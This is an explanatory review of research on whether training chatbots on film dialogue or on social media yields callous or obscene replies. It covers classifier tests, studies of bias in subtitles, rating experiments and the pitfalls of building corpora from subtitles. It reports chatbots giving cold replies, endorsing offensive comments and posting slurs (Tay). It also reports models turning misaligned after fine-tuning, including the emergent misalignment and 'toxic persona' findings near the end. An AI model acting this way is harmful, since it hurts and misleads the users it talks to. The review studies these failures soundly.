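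Von Boguszewski and colleagues also tested how well classifiers trained on tweets work on films, using the labelled tweets from which Davidson and colleagues had built their classifier. They report macro F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either is low. The macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three categories, so the rare hateful category counts as much as the common normal one.

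| Type of classifier | Tested on tweets | Tested on the six films |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| LSTM (processes words in sequence) | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| BERT (pre-trained on general text) | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The two simpler classifiers did far worse on films than on tweets. The bag-of-words model scored only 0.62 on normal lines, although these made up 84% of the dataset. Unless it was doing worse than chance, it must have wrongly flagged about half of them. BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of other text, did no worse on films. It had probably learned enough English from that text to rely less on how Twitter users write.

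These results give reason to doubt the corpus counts, because the classifier that produced them also relies mainly on words and short word sequences. It can't have failed in quite the same way, since it flagged only 3% of the Cornell lines, not half. But it may still have missed a good deal of abuse in the scripts, or flagged lines that weren't abusive. Repeating the comparison with a BERT classifier would be an easy way to check.

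Training on labels from films also improves detection. When von Boguszewski and colleagues trained on five of the six films and tested on the other, the bag-of-words score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and BERT reached 0.81. Labeling a few thousand lines of a film corpus first would help a developer measure how much abuse it contains.

Even a perfect count of abuse in these films or the Cornell scripts might not describe the subtitles that developers download. *Representation of professions in entertainment media* examines 135,998 English subtitle files from OpenSubtitles, a large public collection. From 2010 to 2017, television episodes in the collection outnumbered films by more than three to one. Drama and comedy were the most common genres. Many television channels restrict swearing, so the collection could well be less obscene than a set of film scripts. Subtitlers may also soften swear words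 or omit them to save space. Less swearing would not make the characters less callous to each other.

### Violence and prejudice

Developers might not want a chatbot to copy some film dialogue even if it contains no offensive words. *Trends of Violence in Movies over the Past Half Century* (Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) found an overall increase in talk of killing in a study of more than 160,000 films. The increase also appeared in films outside the crime genre, and among both male and female characters.

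Gardiner's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* describes how researchers searched the dialogue of films released between 1970 and 2020 for verbs such as "kill" and "murder". They counted statements like "She killed X" but not questions, denials or passive sentences, and they ignored shooting and stabbing. Gardiner reports that 6.97% of the films contained such language. The method was deliberately cautious, so the true amount of violent talk must be higher.

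The trend gives developers a reason to check the age of the films in a corpus, but a character who says "She killed my brother" is not being obscene or callous, and might even be asking for sympathy. Talk of killing is a problem for a chatbot mainly when it is a threat, and the study's count does not separate threats from reports. The count also excludes social media, so it can't show that films are more violent than Twitter.

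Prejudice is closer to callousness, since it often involves contempt for a group of people. In *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021) examined English subtitles from 700 films from Bollywood, the Mumbai film industry, over seven decades, and compared them with Hollywood films. One line from a successful Bollywood film contains no rude words but likens a girl who is alone to an open treasure.

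Khadilkar and colleagues measured such attitudes across hundreds of films with a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. They checked whether words for occupations were closer to male words such as "he" than to female ones such as "she". In both industries, occupations were closer to the male words, but the difference shrank over time. It was larger in action films than in romances, and largest in Hollywood action films. The age and genre of the films in a corpus therefore affect how much of this bias a chatbot is trained on.

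They also trained BERT further on the subtitles and had it fill in missing words. Given "A beautiful woman should have ___ skin", the original model's first choice was "soft". After training on film subtitles, its first choice was "fair", for both Bollywood and Hollywood films and for films from both before 1970 and after 2000. A model trained on these subtitles could still learn this preference for light skin even if every obscene line were removed.

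The Bollywood films lacked some of the extreme abuse found on social media. An earlier study of Indian social media had found words such as "terrorists" closely associated with Muslims. Khadilkar and colleagues did not find these associations in the films, although milder insults such as "traitor" had begun to appear in recent decades. They credit India's film certification board, which can remove offensive material or ban a film. The result is some direct evidence that films contain less extreme abuse, but the reason is censorship rather than the skill of professional writers, and other countries' films may be censored less.

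### Counting callous replies

None of these counts measures how often people respond to someone's feelings with indifference. Doing so requires a definition that readers can apply to a reply in context. Zhang (2022), in *Malevolent Dialogue Response Detection and Evaluation*, provides one of the most detailed. The thesis draws on research into emotion, psychology and ethics to divide unpleasant replies into 17 categories. Several of them describe callousness well:

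| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconcernedness | Indifference to other people's needs and feelings | "I'm not interested at all." |
| Detachment | Not wanting a connection with others | "Get away from me." |
| Blame | Passing one's own fault on to others | "It's your fault." |
| Arrogance | Mocking or looking down on others | "I'm smart but you are dumb." |

Only "dumb" might appear on a list of offensive words. Obscenity has its own category, which covers inappropriate sexual talk, so the two faults that Xie and colleagues mention together remain separate.

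Zhang asked 30 people how they would react to a chatbot that produced each kind of reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement with four statements, including that the reply would make them uncomfortable and that they would stop using the system. Obscenity scored 4 on all four statements. Blame scored 5 on three, including discomfort and stopping use, and unconcernedness scored 4 on those two. The group was small, and participants judged descriptions of the categories rather than real conversations. But if their answers are a fair guide, developers who concentrate on obscenity may be overlooking replies that people mind at least as much.

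Zhang then had workers apply the categories to 6,000 Twitter conversations. They labelled about a third of the 31,380 utterances malevolent, Zhang's term for all 17 categories together. That share does not represent Twitter as a whole. Zhang chose 2,000 of the conversations because they resembled a list of suspicious phrases, and another 2,000 because a classifier was unsure about them. The remaining 2,000 were chosen at random from conversations that the list had not already found.

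The labels show that people can recognise this kind of language fairly consistently. Two of Zhang's workers labelled each conversation, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate study by Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, seven readers judged how suitable replies to toxic remarks were, and their agreement was only 0.1. These readers had a vaguer question and guidelines without examples, while the workers in the first study had to pass a test on the definitions before labelling. Zhang's classifiers also did better when they were given the preceding utterances along with the reply.

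All 6,000 conversations come from Twitter, so the labels can't show whether film characters are more or less callous. Researchers could use the same method to find out, by drawing random pairs of turns from tweets, Reddit threads and film dialogue and having trained readers judge each reply in context. If 2% of replies were callous in one source and 1% in another, about 2,300 replies from each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Tonneau and colleagues labelled nearly nine times that many tweets for each language.

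## What models take over from each source

Counting the abuse in a corpus shows what a model could learn from it, but developers care more about the model's replies, which might contain less abuse than the corpus, about the same amount, or more. Henderson and colleagues ran the same classifier on tweets, Reddit comments, film scripts, and the output of two models they had trained on the tweets.

### Models trained on tweets

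The two models, HRED and VHRED, track the conversation in two layers, much as MEED does. VHRED also adds a random element to each utterance to make its replies more varied. Henderson and colleagues gave both models Twitter conversations from outside the training set. They collected about 750,000 replies from each model by drawing at random according to the model's probabilities, and about 750,000 more from each by searching for the most probable reply.

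| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the corpus | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| HRED, random draw | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, random draw | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED, most probable reply | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, most probable reply | 0.06% | 0.48% |

With random sampling, both models were about as offensive as the tweets, as expected of models that learn to match the proportions in their corpus. The classifier's mistakes matter less here than in a comparison between tweets and screenplays, because the replies imitate the wording of the tweets.

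The models copied the friendliness of the tweets less well. The tweets averaged 0.40 on the sentiment scale from −1 to +1, while the randomly drawn replies of both models averaged 0.20. Vague replies could explain the drop, since they have no particular tone and score close to zero.

When the program searched for the most probable reply instead, with no change to the training, HRED produced offensive language about a twentieth as often as before, and VHRED about an eighth as often.

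### Why the choice of reply matters

The search method, beam search, keeps several unfinished replies at each step, extends each by a word and discards the less probable ones. At the end it returns the most probable complete reply it found. Vinyals and Le describe it as less greedy than always taking the most probable next word, which can miss a good reply that starts with an unusual word.

Suppose a model gives a hundred different insults a probability of 0.04% each, or 4% in total, and gives "I don't know" a probability of 3%. Drawing replies at random will produce an insult about once in 25 replies, but a search for the most probable reply will always return "I don't know" if nothing else is more likely. Any particular offensive reply is usually improbable because people have many ways of being offensive. An exception might be a reply to an insult, where one rude answer could be more likely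 than any other reply.

Beam search therefore hides most of the offensive language a model has learned without removing it. The language can return if the developer switches to random sampling, which there is reason to do because the most probable replies are often dull. For example, a model trained on Reddit in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) answered "hello!" with "i don't know."

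Always choosing the most probable reply may, however, make a program more callous, as it did in the earlier example of the failed test, where that reply was "who cares". Brush-offs tend to be short and similar to one another, so they are more likely than elaborate insults to rank as the most probable reply. The classifier doesn't count polite brush-offs, so the figure of 0.21% is weak evidence of how callous HRED was.

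### What the Tay case can show

The best-known example of a chatbot posting abuse is Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 and took offline after it posted racial slurs. Henderson and colleagues cite the case as a warning about training data, writing that the slurs had been in "the content Tay was trained on".

Microsoft might have trained its chatbot Tay on slurs before releasing it, or Tay might have picked them up afterwards from users' messages. Popular accounts mostly blame the users. Henderson and colleagues cite a study of Tay by Neff and Nagy but don't distinguish between the two explanations.

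Tay is poor evidence for or against any corpus unless we know whether its slurs came from the original training data or from users. A cleaner corpus would have helped if they were in the training data. If they came from users, a chatbot trained entirely on film dialogue would have been just as vulnerable, provided that it also learned from its users or repeated what they typed.

### How empathetic Reddit-trained models seem

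Rashkin and colleagues tested whether models trained on Reddit respond well to people's feelings. They trained models to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. Some were generative models, which compose a reply word by word, and others were retrieval models, which choose the most suitable reply from a list of replies written by people. In the basic version, the list contained a million Reddit utterances.

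The test conversations came from EmpatheticDialogues, and the models replied as the listener. Like the human listeners, they received the speaker's words but not the label for the speaker's emotion. Rashkin and colleagues asked online workers to rate how much each reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, how relevant it was and how fluent it was, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("very much"). Each model received at least 100 ratings.

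| Replies | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, trained on Reddit | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generative, fine-tuned on workers' conversations | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Retrieval, choosing from Reddit replies | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Same retrieval model, choosing from workers' replies | 3.45 | 3.55 | 4.47 |
| Retrieval, fine-tuned, choosing from workers' replies | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
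| Human listeners | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

Fine-tuning used only about 22,300 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, yet it raised the generative model's empathy score by almost a whole point.

Both models that relied on Reddit alone scored below "somewhat" for empathy, but the generative one trailed the human listeners by more on relevance (2.34 points) than on empathy (1.88). Raters will rarely think that a reply shows understanding if it is unrelated to what the speaker said, so some of the apparent coldness probably came from the model's failure to follow the conversation.

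The published examples show how hard it is to tell a callous reply from a reasonable one. In one, a speaker says that someone came to their door with a gun the other day. The generative model trained on Reddit answered, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." That would be hurtful to a frightened friend, but it is a reasonable response to a stranger on a forum where people make things up. After fine-tuning, the model replied, "Oh no! What did you do?"

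Another fine-tuned version, which also received a guess at the conversation's topic, replied to the same speaker, "I'm glad to hear that." The phrase is kind, and the model could easily have learned it from kind people, but this reply is worse than the Reddit model's because it came at the wrong moment.

The two middle retrieval rows in the table give the best evidence that the source matters, because they use the same model and differ only in the list of replies it chooses from. Replacing Reddit replies with workers' replies closed nearly half the gap in empathy between the model and human listeners. Relevance also improved, partly because the workers' replies came from conversations similar to the test ones.

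A retrieval model built on BERT shows both effects. When a parent says that their son has failed his exams, the model replies from the Reddit list with "Hopefully his mistakes can help you know what not to do on the tests." and from the workers' list with "Oh no! I'm so sorry! I hope you could pull your grade up!" The second reply is much warmer, but it addresses the parent as if they had taken the exams.

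A better model can also score higher on empathy without kinder training data. Rashkin and colleagues trained a slightly larger generative model for longer on the same Reddit conversations, and its empathy score was 2.8, compared with 2.3 for the smaller model. Fine-tuning improved the smaller model's score by about twice as much.

This experiment compares a very large, unselected collection of Reddit conversations with conversations between people who were instructed to discuss feelings. It supports the view that models learn empathy poorly from Reddit, but it doesn't show that they would learn it better from film dialogue, which wasn't written under such instructions.

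### Agreeing with abusive people

A chatbot can also cause offence by agreeing with something offensive. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Just Say No* with 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They deliberately included many from forums known for toxicity and many whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. They then had two models write the next comment in each thread.

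One was DialoGPT, which its developers had trained on 147 million Reddit threads after removing those with offensive phrases. The other was GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Baheti and colleagues told GPT-3 that it was continuing a conversation between people on Reddit, so its replies may differ from those it would give to other prompts. Five workers judged which comments in each thread were offensive and which agreed with earlier ones. A label counted if at least two workers chose it.

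Reddit users expressed agreement in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to inoffensive ones. This tendency was weaker in both models, which were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment often don't reply to it. If ten readers find a comment disgusting and scroll past, while two like it and write "so true", the corpus contains two replies, both approving. A model trained on the thread can't learn from the ten who stayed silent. Public forums would have this problem even if most of their users were decent people.

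In an example from Baheti and colleagues, a user of a forum for atheists calls religious people who think they have a licence from God "psychotics", adding a swear word. A chatbot replies, "Thank you for saying what I was thinking!" The reply is polite on its own, so a word list would pass it, as would a classifier that ignored the comment before it.

Many other offensive replies also contained no profanity. The workers found 389 of GPT-3's 2,000 replies offensive, and about 40% of these contained a word or phrase from a list of profanities. DialoGPT gave 179 offensive replies, of which only about 3% contained profanity, compared with 66% of the offensive comments by Reddit users. Filtering out threads with offensive phrases from DialoGPT's training data had evidently removed most of the swearing from its output, but not personal attacks in clean language.

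Baheti and colleagues also tested Blender, the Facebook chatbot called BlenderBot in the comparison with MEED2. Its developers had pre-trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 polite conversations. Two readers judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 13.6% of Blender's replies offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's, a difference too large to be an accident of sampling. Blender agreed with the offensive comment more often than DialoGPT did, 26.0% of the time compared with 21.2%, but that difference amounts to 12 replies and could easily be due to chance.

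Even so, fine-tuning on polite conversation didn't stop Blender from agreeing. It often began its replies with phrases like "I know right?", which are friendly in most conversations. A chatbot that has learned to support whoever is talking will also support someone who is insulting a third person.

Film dialogue might have less of this bias, because a screenwriter who has one character say something vile usually has to write how the others respond, including those who disapprove. This is a guess, since Baheti and colleagues studied only Reddit threads.

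### Replies from models trained on films

Training on movie subtitles does not reliably produce warm chatbots either. Vinyals and Le published several conversations with their subtitle-trained model, including a long one about morality. When the user asks what is immoral, the model answers, "the fact that you have a child." The user later says they are quite upset and asks again for a definition of morality, and the model replies, "i'm not ashamed of being a philosopher!" Near the end, the user says they like the discussion, and the model replies that it is not in the mood for a philosophical debate.

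None of these replies contains a swear word, but a person who gave them would seem cold or hostile. The model was probably producing plausible film lines without following the conversation. In other samples it is agreeable enough, saying that the purpose of life is "to serve the greater good" and that Bill Gates is a good man. Vinyals and Le chose the samples to show what the model could do, so the samples are not evidence of how often it sounded unkind.

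The same paper describes a smaller model of the same type, trained on chats between an IT helpdesk and its customers. The model picked up the professional manner of these chats, asking whether it can help with anything else and signing off with "have a nice night" or "take care". But when a user wrote "hi, i forgot my password", it answered "ok great". Helpdesk staff often write "ok great", presumably without meaning that they are pleased about the customer's problem.

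In *#MeToo* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser tested how chatbots respond to sexual harassment. They based 35 prompts on messages their own chatbot had received from real users, ranging from questions about its gender to sexual insults and demands. They sent the prompts to voice assistants, rule-based chatbots, chatbots designed for sexual conversation and four systems trained on conversations, and collected 689 replies in all.

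The four learned systems had different training data:

- NeuralConvo is a remake of Vinyals and Le's chatbot. It probably learned from film dialogue, because the instructions for its software use the Cornell film scripts. Hugging Face, the company whose founders built the demonstration, says only that it reproduces Vinyals and Le's results.
- Cleverbot learns from its past conversations with users.
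- A retrieval system uses a method that researchers developed with Twitter conversations.
- Cercas Curry and Rieser's own model learned from 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages, which they had filtered for profanity.

As a group, these systems mostly gave replies that made no sense in context. Some replies returned the user's insults, and others could be read as flirting. Two of the replies would be harmless in a different conversation. NeuralConvo answered "I love watching porn" with "What shows do you prefer", and the model trained on filtered Reddit messages answered a user's question about the size of its breasts with "How about you ask me?"

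Cercas Curry and Rieser conclude that biased data is not the cause, since their own model was trained on clean data and still seemed flirtatious. They attribute the problem to how people interpret replies. This plausibly explains the two examples, but the experiment doesn't rule out bad data. A profanity filter doesn't remove flirting, so the model could have learned to flirt from the messages that remained. The experiment does show that deleting obscene words isn't enough to prevent replies that sound obscene in context.

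The study also doesn't show whether film dialogue made NeuralConvo better or worse than the other learned systems, because it reports their results together and the systems differ in design as well as data. When a system repeats a user's insult, the wording comes from the user, so the corpus may matter little.

### The same designs trained on both sources

A 2019 study by Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, comes close to the experiment needed to test the argument for film dialogue. They trained HRED, VHRED and the related VHCR separately on the Cornell film scripts and on 109,000 conversations from r/CasualConversation, the Reddit forum that Xie, Li and Pu later used. They also made a second version of every model, with extra training to help it keep track of the emotion and meaning of each utterance,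 for a total of six chatbots per source.

People then chatted with the bots about anything they liked. After at least three turns with a bot, they rated it from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 565 sets of ratings, between 36 and 56 for each bot. The table shows their results averaged over the six bots trained on each source.

| Rating, out of 7 | Film scripts | Reddit |
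|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.26 | 2.68 |
| Fluency | 3.60 | 4.36 |
| Diversity of replies | 3.59 | 4.22 |
| Relatedness to what the user said | 2.36 | 2.49 |
| Empathy | 2.59 | 3.12 |

The Reddit bots did better on every measure. For empathy, each of the six scored 0.26 to 0.78 points higher than its counterpart trained on films. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the sources in the sum of the five ratings, but they report no separate test for empathy. Each bot's average is uncertain by roughly 0.35 points either way, so a single pair is weak evidence. But if the source made no difference, the Reddit bot would score higher in all six pairs only about once in 64 times.

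In Rashkin and colleagues' experiment, the less empathetic models were also much less relevant, so the two problems were hard to separate. Here the Reddit bots scored barely higher than the film bots on relatedness, but people still found them more empathetic. Fluency is a more likely alternative explanation than relevance, because the bots differed more in fluency than in empathy, and people may find clumsy English cold.

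In a published conversation, a user tells a film-trained HRED bot that they are feeling sad, and the bot answers "no." When the user insists, it says, "i'm sorry, i'm sorry. i don't want to know." When a user told a Reddit-trained bot that they had been working too hard on a deadline, it replied, "hey man, i'm sorry you're having a rough day!" The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the Reddit bot had the extra training on emotion. The film bot also repeats "i'm sorry" in answer to different remarks, so its apology may be no more meaningful than its refusal to listen.

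One of the Reddit bots also reproduced habits of the site's users. Its reply to a question about love was that it had sent the user a "dm" (a private message). When the researchers had it converse with itself, its responses included a claim that it had been on Reddit for a long time.

Several things besides the tone of the corpora could have favoured Reddit. The Reddit conversations were longer, with a median of seven utterances against three for the films, so the bots trained on them probably had more text to learn from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also searched for good training settings for all the Reddit models, but reused settings from earlier papers for the three basic film models. The Reddit conversations also came from r/CasualConversation, a forum for friendly chat, and a corpus of political arguments might well have produced colder bots than the films did.

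Still, the result counts against the general claim that film dialogue makes a chatbot kinder than social media does, because at least one social-media corpus seems to have done better than the film scripts Xie and colleagues used to train MEED.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not count obscene replies. Saleh and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, later did so, but only for Reddit. They trained VHRED on conversations from the same forum, and it used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test utterances. Without a film-trained VHRED for comparison, that figure can't show which source leads to more swearing. It also can't be compared with the 2.28% of Cornell lines that the earlier classifier called offensive, because that classifier judged whole lines rather than counting swear words.

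Saleh and colleagues write that training on film scripts or online conversations often leads to offensive replies. One study they cite, by Henderson and colleagues, measured offensive replies only from models trained on Twitter. No published study appears to have trained the same model design separately on each source and counted the obscene replies. The experiment would be cheap by current standards, since the corpora, model designs and classifiers already exist.

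### Evidence from larger language models

These models were far smaller than current ones, and most were trained only on conversations. A developer today is more likely to start with a language model whose responses are already polite and train it further. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined how further training on posts from X, formerly Twitter, affects such a model in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*.

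Xing and colleagues defined junk as posts that get attention but have little substance. Their junk set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while their control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens that had received no such response. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. They trained four models further on these posts, then on 5,000 examples of following instructions so the models would act as assistants again. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for one of the models, Llama 3 8B.

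| Measure | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

The personality scores come from a multiple-choice questionnaire. Of these scores, psychopathy is the closest to callousness because it includes a lack of concern for others. Training on short, popular posts gave the model a much higher psychopathy score than training on long posts that got little attention, although nobody had selected the posts for rudeness.

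The control posts also raised the psychopathy score, from 2.2 to 39.7. Posts from X in general may have caused this, or further training on almost any text may have weakened the model's earlier training in good behaviour. Xing and colleagues point out that even clean fine-tuning can change how safely a model behaves, which is why they included a control set. A second control set, of film dialogue, would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations, though film lines are often short too, so they might share some of the junk posts' faults.

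The psychopathy score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk in the training text, although the difference between the extremes was large. It was 29.4 at 50% junk, lower than with no junk at all, and 74.1 at 80%. A model that picks a callous answer in a questionnaire won't necessarily write callous replies to users, and Xing and colleagues did not count callous or obscene replies.

Research by OpenAI gives a reason to worry about fiction as well. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security flaws, can start behaving badly on unrelated topics, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the cause inside the model, using a program that separates the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular kind of text.

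Turning up one feature pushed the original model towards bad behaviour more strongly than turning up any other. In the pre-training data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a kind of character and not just a single trait such as rudeness.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* does not single out films, and these characters could equally come from novels or history. But films contain many villains, and professional writers work hard to make them convincing. A film's plot shows the audience that the villain is wrong. A corpus of dialogue pairs leaves out the plot, so training raises the probability of the villain's replies in the same way as the hero's.

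Other researchers doubt that a model that misbehaves after such fine-tuning is simply playing a villain. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness but sometimes reached the top of the scale on values such as loyalty and authority. None of the characters' answers matched those of models fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers think this fine-tuning damages the model's usual character as an assistant instead of replacing it with a villain.

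For film dialogue, the role-play result matters more than the dispute about its cause. Models that imitated cruel characters gave answers showing less care for others, and a model trained on film scripts has to imitate many such characters.

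## Turning subtitle files into conversations

Because scripts are scarce, developers who want large amounts of film dialogue have to use subtitle files. They must guess where each turn and each conversation ends, and a wrong guess can attribute one character's words to another. This can make a kind reply look callous.

In *A Large-Scale Dataset for Empathetic Response Generation*, Welivita, Xie and Pu (2021) describe how they handled this for EDOS (Emotional Dialogues in OpenSubtitles), a collection of one million dialogues from film and television subtitles. They discarded most of the text they started with.

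| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| English subtitle files | 441 million sentences in 447,000 files |
| Sentences grouped into turns and dialogues | 9 million dialogues |
| Cleaned dialogues | 4 million dialogues |
| Emotional dialogues (EDOS) | 1 million dialogues |

Measured in tokens, the cleaned dialogues amount to about a tenth of the original text, and EDOS to 1 or 2%.

### What the files contain

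Users upload subtitles to the OpenSubtitles website, often several versions for the same film. Lison, Tiedemann and Kouylekov (2018) converted a copy of the site's database into *OpenSubtitles2018*, a corpus of 3.7 million files in 60 languages. The 447,000 English files cover 140,000 films and episodes, or about three files for each. Keeping one file per film or episode would reduce the 441 million English sentences to roughly 138 million.

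Each file contains numbered blocks of text and the times when they appear and disappear. A sentence can run across two blocks, and two speakers can share a block. Lison and colleagues used punctuation, capital letters and the time between blocks to divide the text into sentences. They also corrected about four million English tokens, mainly because the software used to read some subtitles off the video image made mistakes.

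Even a perfectly corrected subtitle file contains a shortened version of what the actors say, because a subtitle has at most two lines of 40 to 50 characters and stays on screen for one to six seconds. Subtitlers can easily cut words that soften a reply without adding information. If an actor says "Oh, sweetheart, I'm afraid he's not coming back", a subtitler might write only "He's not coming back", which sounds much colder.

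Subtitles may not contain a screenwriter's own words, because English subtitles for a foreign film are translations. Lison and Doğruöz report in *Detecting Machine-translated Subtitles in Large Parallel Corpora* that online translation programs produced a substantial number of the subtitles in such collections. One EDOS dialogue in *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* is probably from a Korean programme, because a presenter at a comedy contest addresses a colleague as Hyo-jin. The argument that professional writers produce better dialogue is weaker for translated subtitles, because the translation may have lost the tone the writer intended.

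Tiedemann and Luo (2026), in *OpenSubtitles2024*, describe a new edition of the collection, twice the size of the last, with 7.7 million files and 40 billion tokens in 92 languages and language variants. They built it to develop and test translation systems and multilingual language models. According to the download page, OPUS's *OpenSubtitles*, using alternative uploads of the same subtitles produces a lot of repetition, so a developer shouldn't expect the new edition to contain twice as many different conversations.

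### Working out who is speaking

A classifier divides a file into turns by predicting whether each pair of neighbouring sentences has the same speaker. Welivita and colleagues rebuilt a classifier that Lison and another researcher designed in 2016. Its designers obtained training examples by matching subtitles with scripts.

The classifier uses the words in both sentences, especially each sentence's first and last words. It also uses the film's genre, the number of sentences in the file relative to its running time, and whether the two sentences share a subtitle block. Some clues are more useful in combination. For instance, a question followed by "yes" suggests that the speaker has changed.

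The rebuilt classifier was right 76.69% of the time, close to the 78% that the original designers had reported. People find the task difficult too. But even a short exchange requires several decisions, and if the errors are independent, the probability of getting three in a row right is:

0.7669 × 0.7669 × 0.7669 ≈ 0.45

More than half of four-sentence stretches would then contain at least one mistake. In practice, some films are probably harder than others, so the mistakes may be concentrated in the hard ones. More stretches would then be entirely correct, but the dialogue from the hard films would be very unreliable.

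The following ten-line excerpt is invented. Each line is one sentence, and the classifier does not have the information in the last column.

| Line | Time in seconds | Subtitle | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | Any news from the hospital? | Ben |
| 2 | 3–5 | Mum isn't going to get better. | Anna |
| 3 | 6–7 | I'm so sorry. | Ben |
| 4 | 8–10 | It's her own fault. | Anna |
| 5 | 10–12 | She never gave up smoking. | Anna |
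| 6 | 13–15 | It's all right to be sad. | Ben |
| 7 | 16–18 | No, no, no, no! | Anna |
| 8 | 19–21 | Come here, I've got you. | Ben |
| 9 | 29–31 | Did you feed the cat? | Carl |
| 10 | 32–33 | Yes, twice. | Dina |

The speaker changes after every line except line 4. If the classifier's only mistake is to miss the change between lines 3 and 4, it treats lines 3 to 5 as a single turn. When Anna says that her mother isn't going to get better, Ben then appears to answer, "I'm so sorry. It's her own fault. She never gave up smoking."

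In the film, Ben is kind and Anna is angry with her dying mother, but in the corpus, Ben blames the mother while talking to Anna. A dialogue model trained on this pair will learn to give a callous reply that no screenwriter wrote.

The classifier made one mistake in this excerpt's nine decisions, fewer than the roughly two expected at its average accuracy. If errors are independent, it would get all nine right only about 9% of the time at that accuracy.

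Mistakes can also make a corpus look kinder, for example by attributing a cruel remark to the person it hurt. Welivita and colleagues did not measure how segmentation errors affect the tone of replies, so it is unclear whether these errors add more callousness than they hide. The errors certainly weaken the connection between a remark and its reply, and a chatbot needs that connection to respond well to someone's feelings.

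Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, point out that when a corpus doesn't separate turns, a model may also learn to continue what the user was saying instead of answering. They trained a retrieval model on subtitles and gave it a conversation in which General Ripper asks, "Do you recognize my voice?" The model chose a line in which the speaker introduces himself as a different general. That line would make sense as the next thing a general says on the telephone, but it doesn't answer the question.

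Even correct turn boundaries wouldn't identify the speakers. In a scene with three characters, the third turn may come from the first speaker or from somebody new, and it may be addressed to either of the others. Newer methods identify speakers by combining subtitles with a film's sound and pictures, but a developer with only the text can't use them. A current large language model would probably guess better than the 2016 classifier, because it can use the meaning of the dialogue.

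### Dividing and cleaning the dialogues

Welivita and colleagues started a new dialogue wherever more than 5 seconds passed between the end of one turn and the start of the next. They chose this limit after plotting the gaps between subtitle blocks. Most gaps lasted less than 3 seconds, and the number of gaps fell sharply between 3 and 5 seconds. If a timestamp was missing, they assumed the two turns belonged to the same dialogue.

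In the excerpt, the 8-second gap between lines 8 and 9 correctly separates the hospital conversation from the one about the cat. If the film had cut to the next scene within 4 seconds, "Did you feed the cat?" would have been treated as the reply to Ben's "Come here, I've got you." The rule can also wrongly split a single conversation. When one character asks for forgiveness and the other takes 6 seconds to answer, the answer ends up in a different dialogue.

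The limit seems to have failed to separate many conversations. The 441 million sentences form 9 million dialogues, an average of 49 sentences per dialogue and only about 20 dialogues per file. A feature film usually has far more than 20 scenes, although many of the files are for shorter television episodes.

The next step was cleaning. Welivita and colleagues removed documentaries, because these mostly don't contain real dialogue. They also deleted speakers' names where a subtitle gave them at the start of a line. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* gives the fullest list of the other rules, which removed any turn that:

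- began with "previously on", as recaps of earlier television episodes do
- simply repeated an earlier turn
- didn't start with a letter, a digit or a quotation mark
- was shorter than 2 tokens or longer than 100
- consisted of less than 60% letters
- used the same words so often that less than two thirds of its tokens were distinct

Whenever they removed a turn, they also discarded everything after it in the same dialogue. This avoids joining two turns that were never next to each other, but a single bad line can cut a conversation short. For example, subtitles for deaf viewers often describe sounds in brackets. If "(door slams)" formed its own turn, the rule about first characters would have removed it, and every turn after it would have been discarded too.

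In the excerpt, line 7 ("No, no, no, no!") breaks the rule on repeated words, so cleaning removes it and Ben's attempt to comfort Anna in line 8. The false reply about smoking remains because it came earlier. Painful scenes in films often end with an apology or a hug, so this cleaning method may tend to keep the conflict but remove the comfort that follows it.

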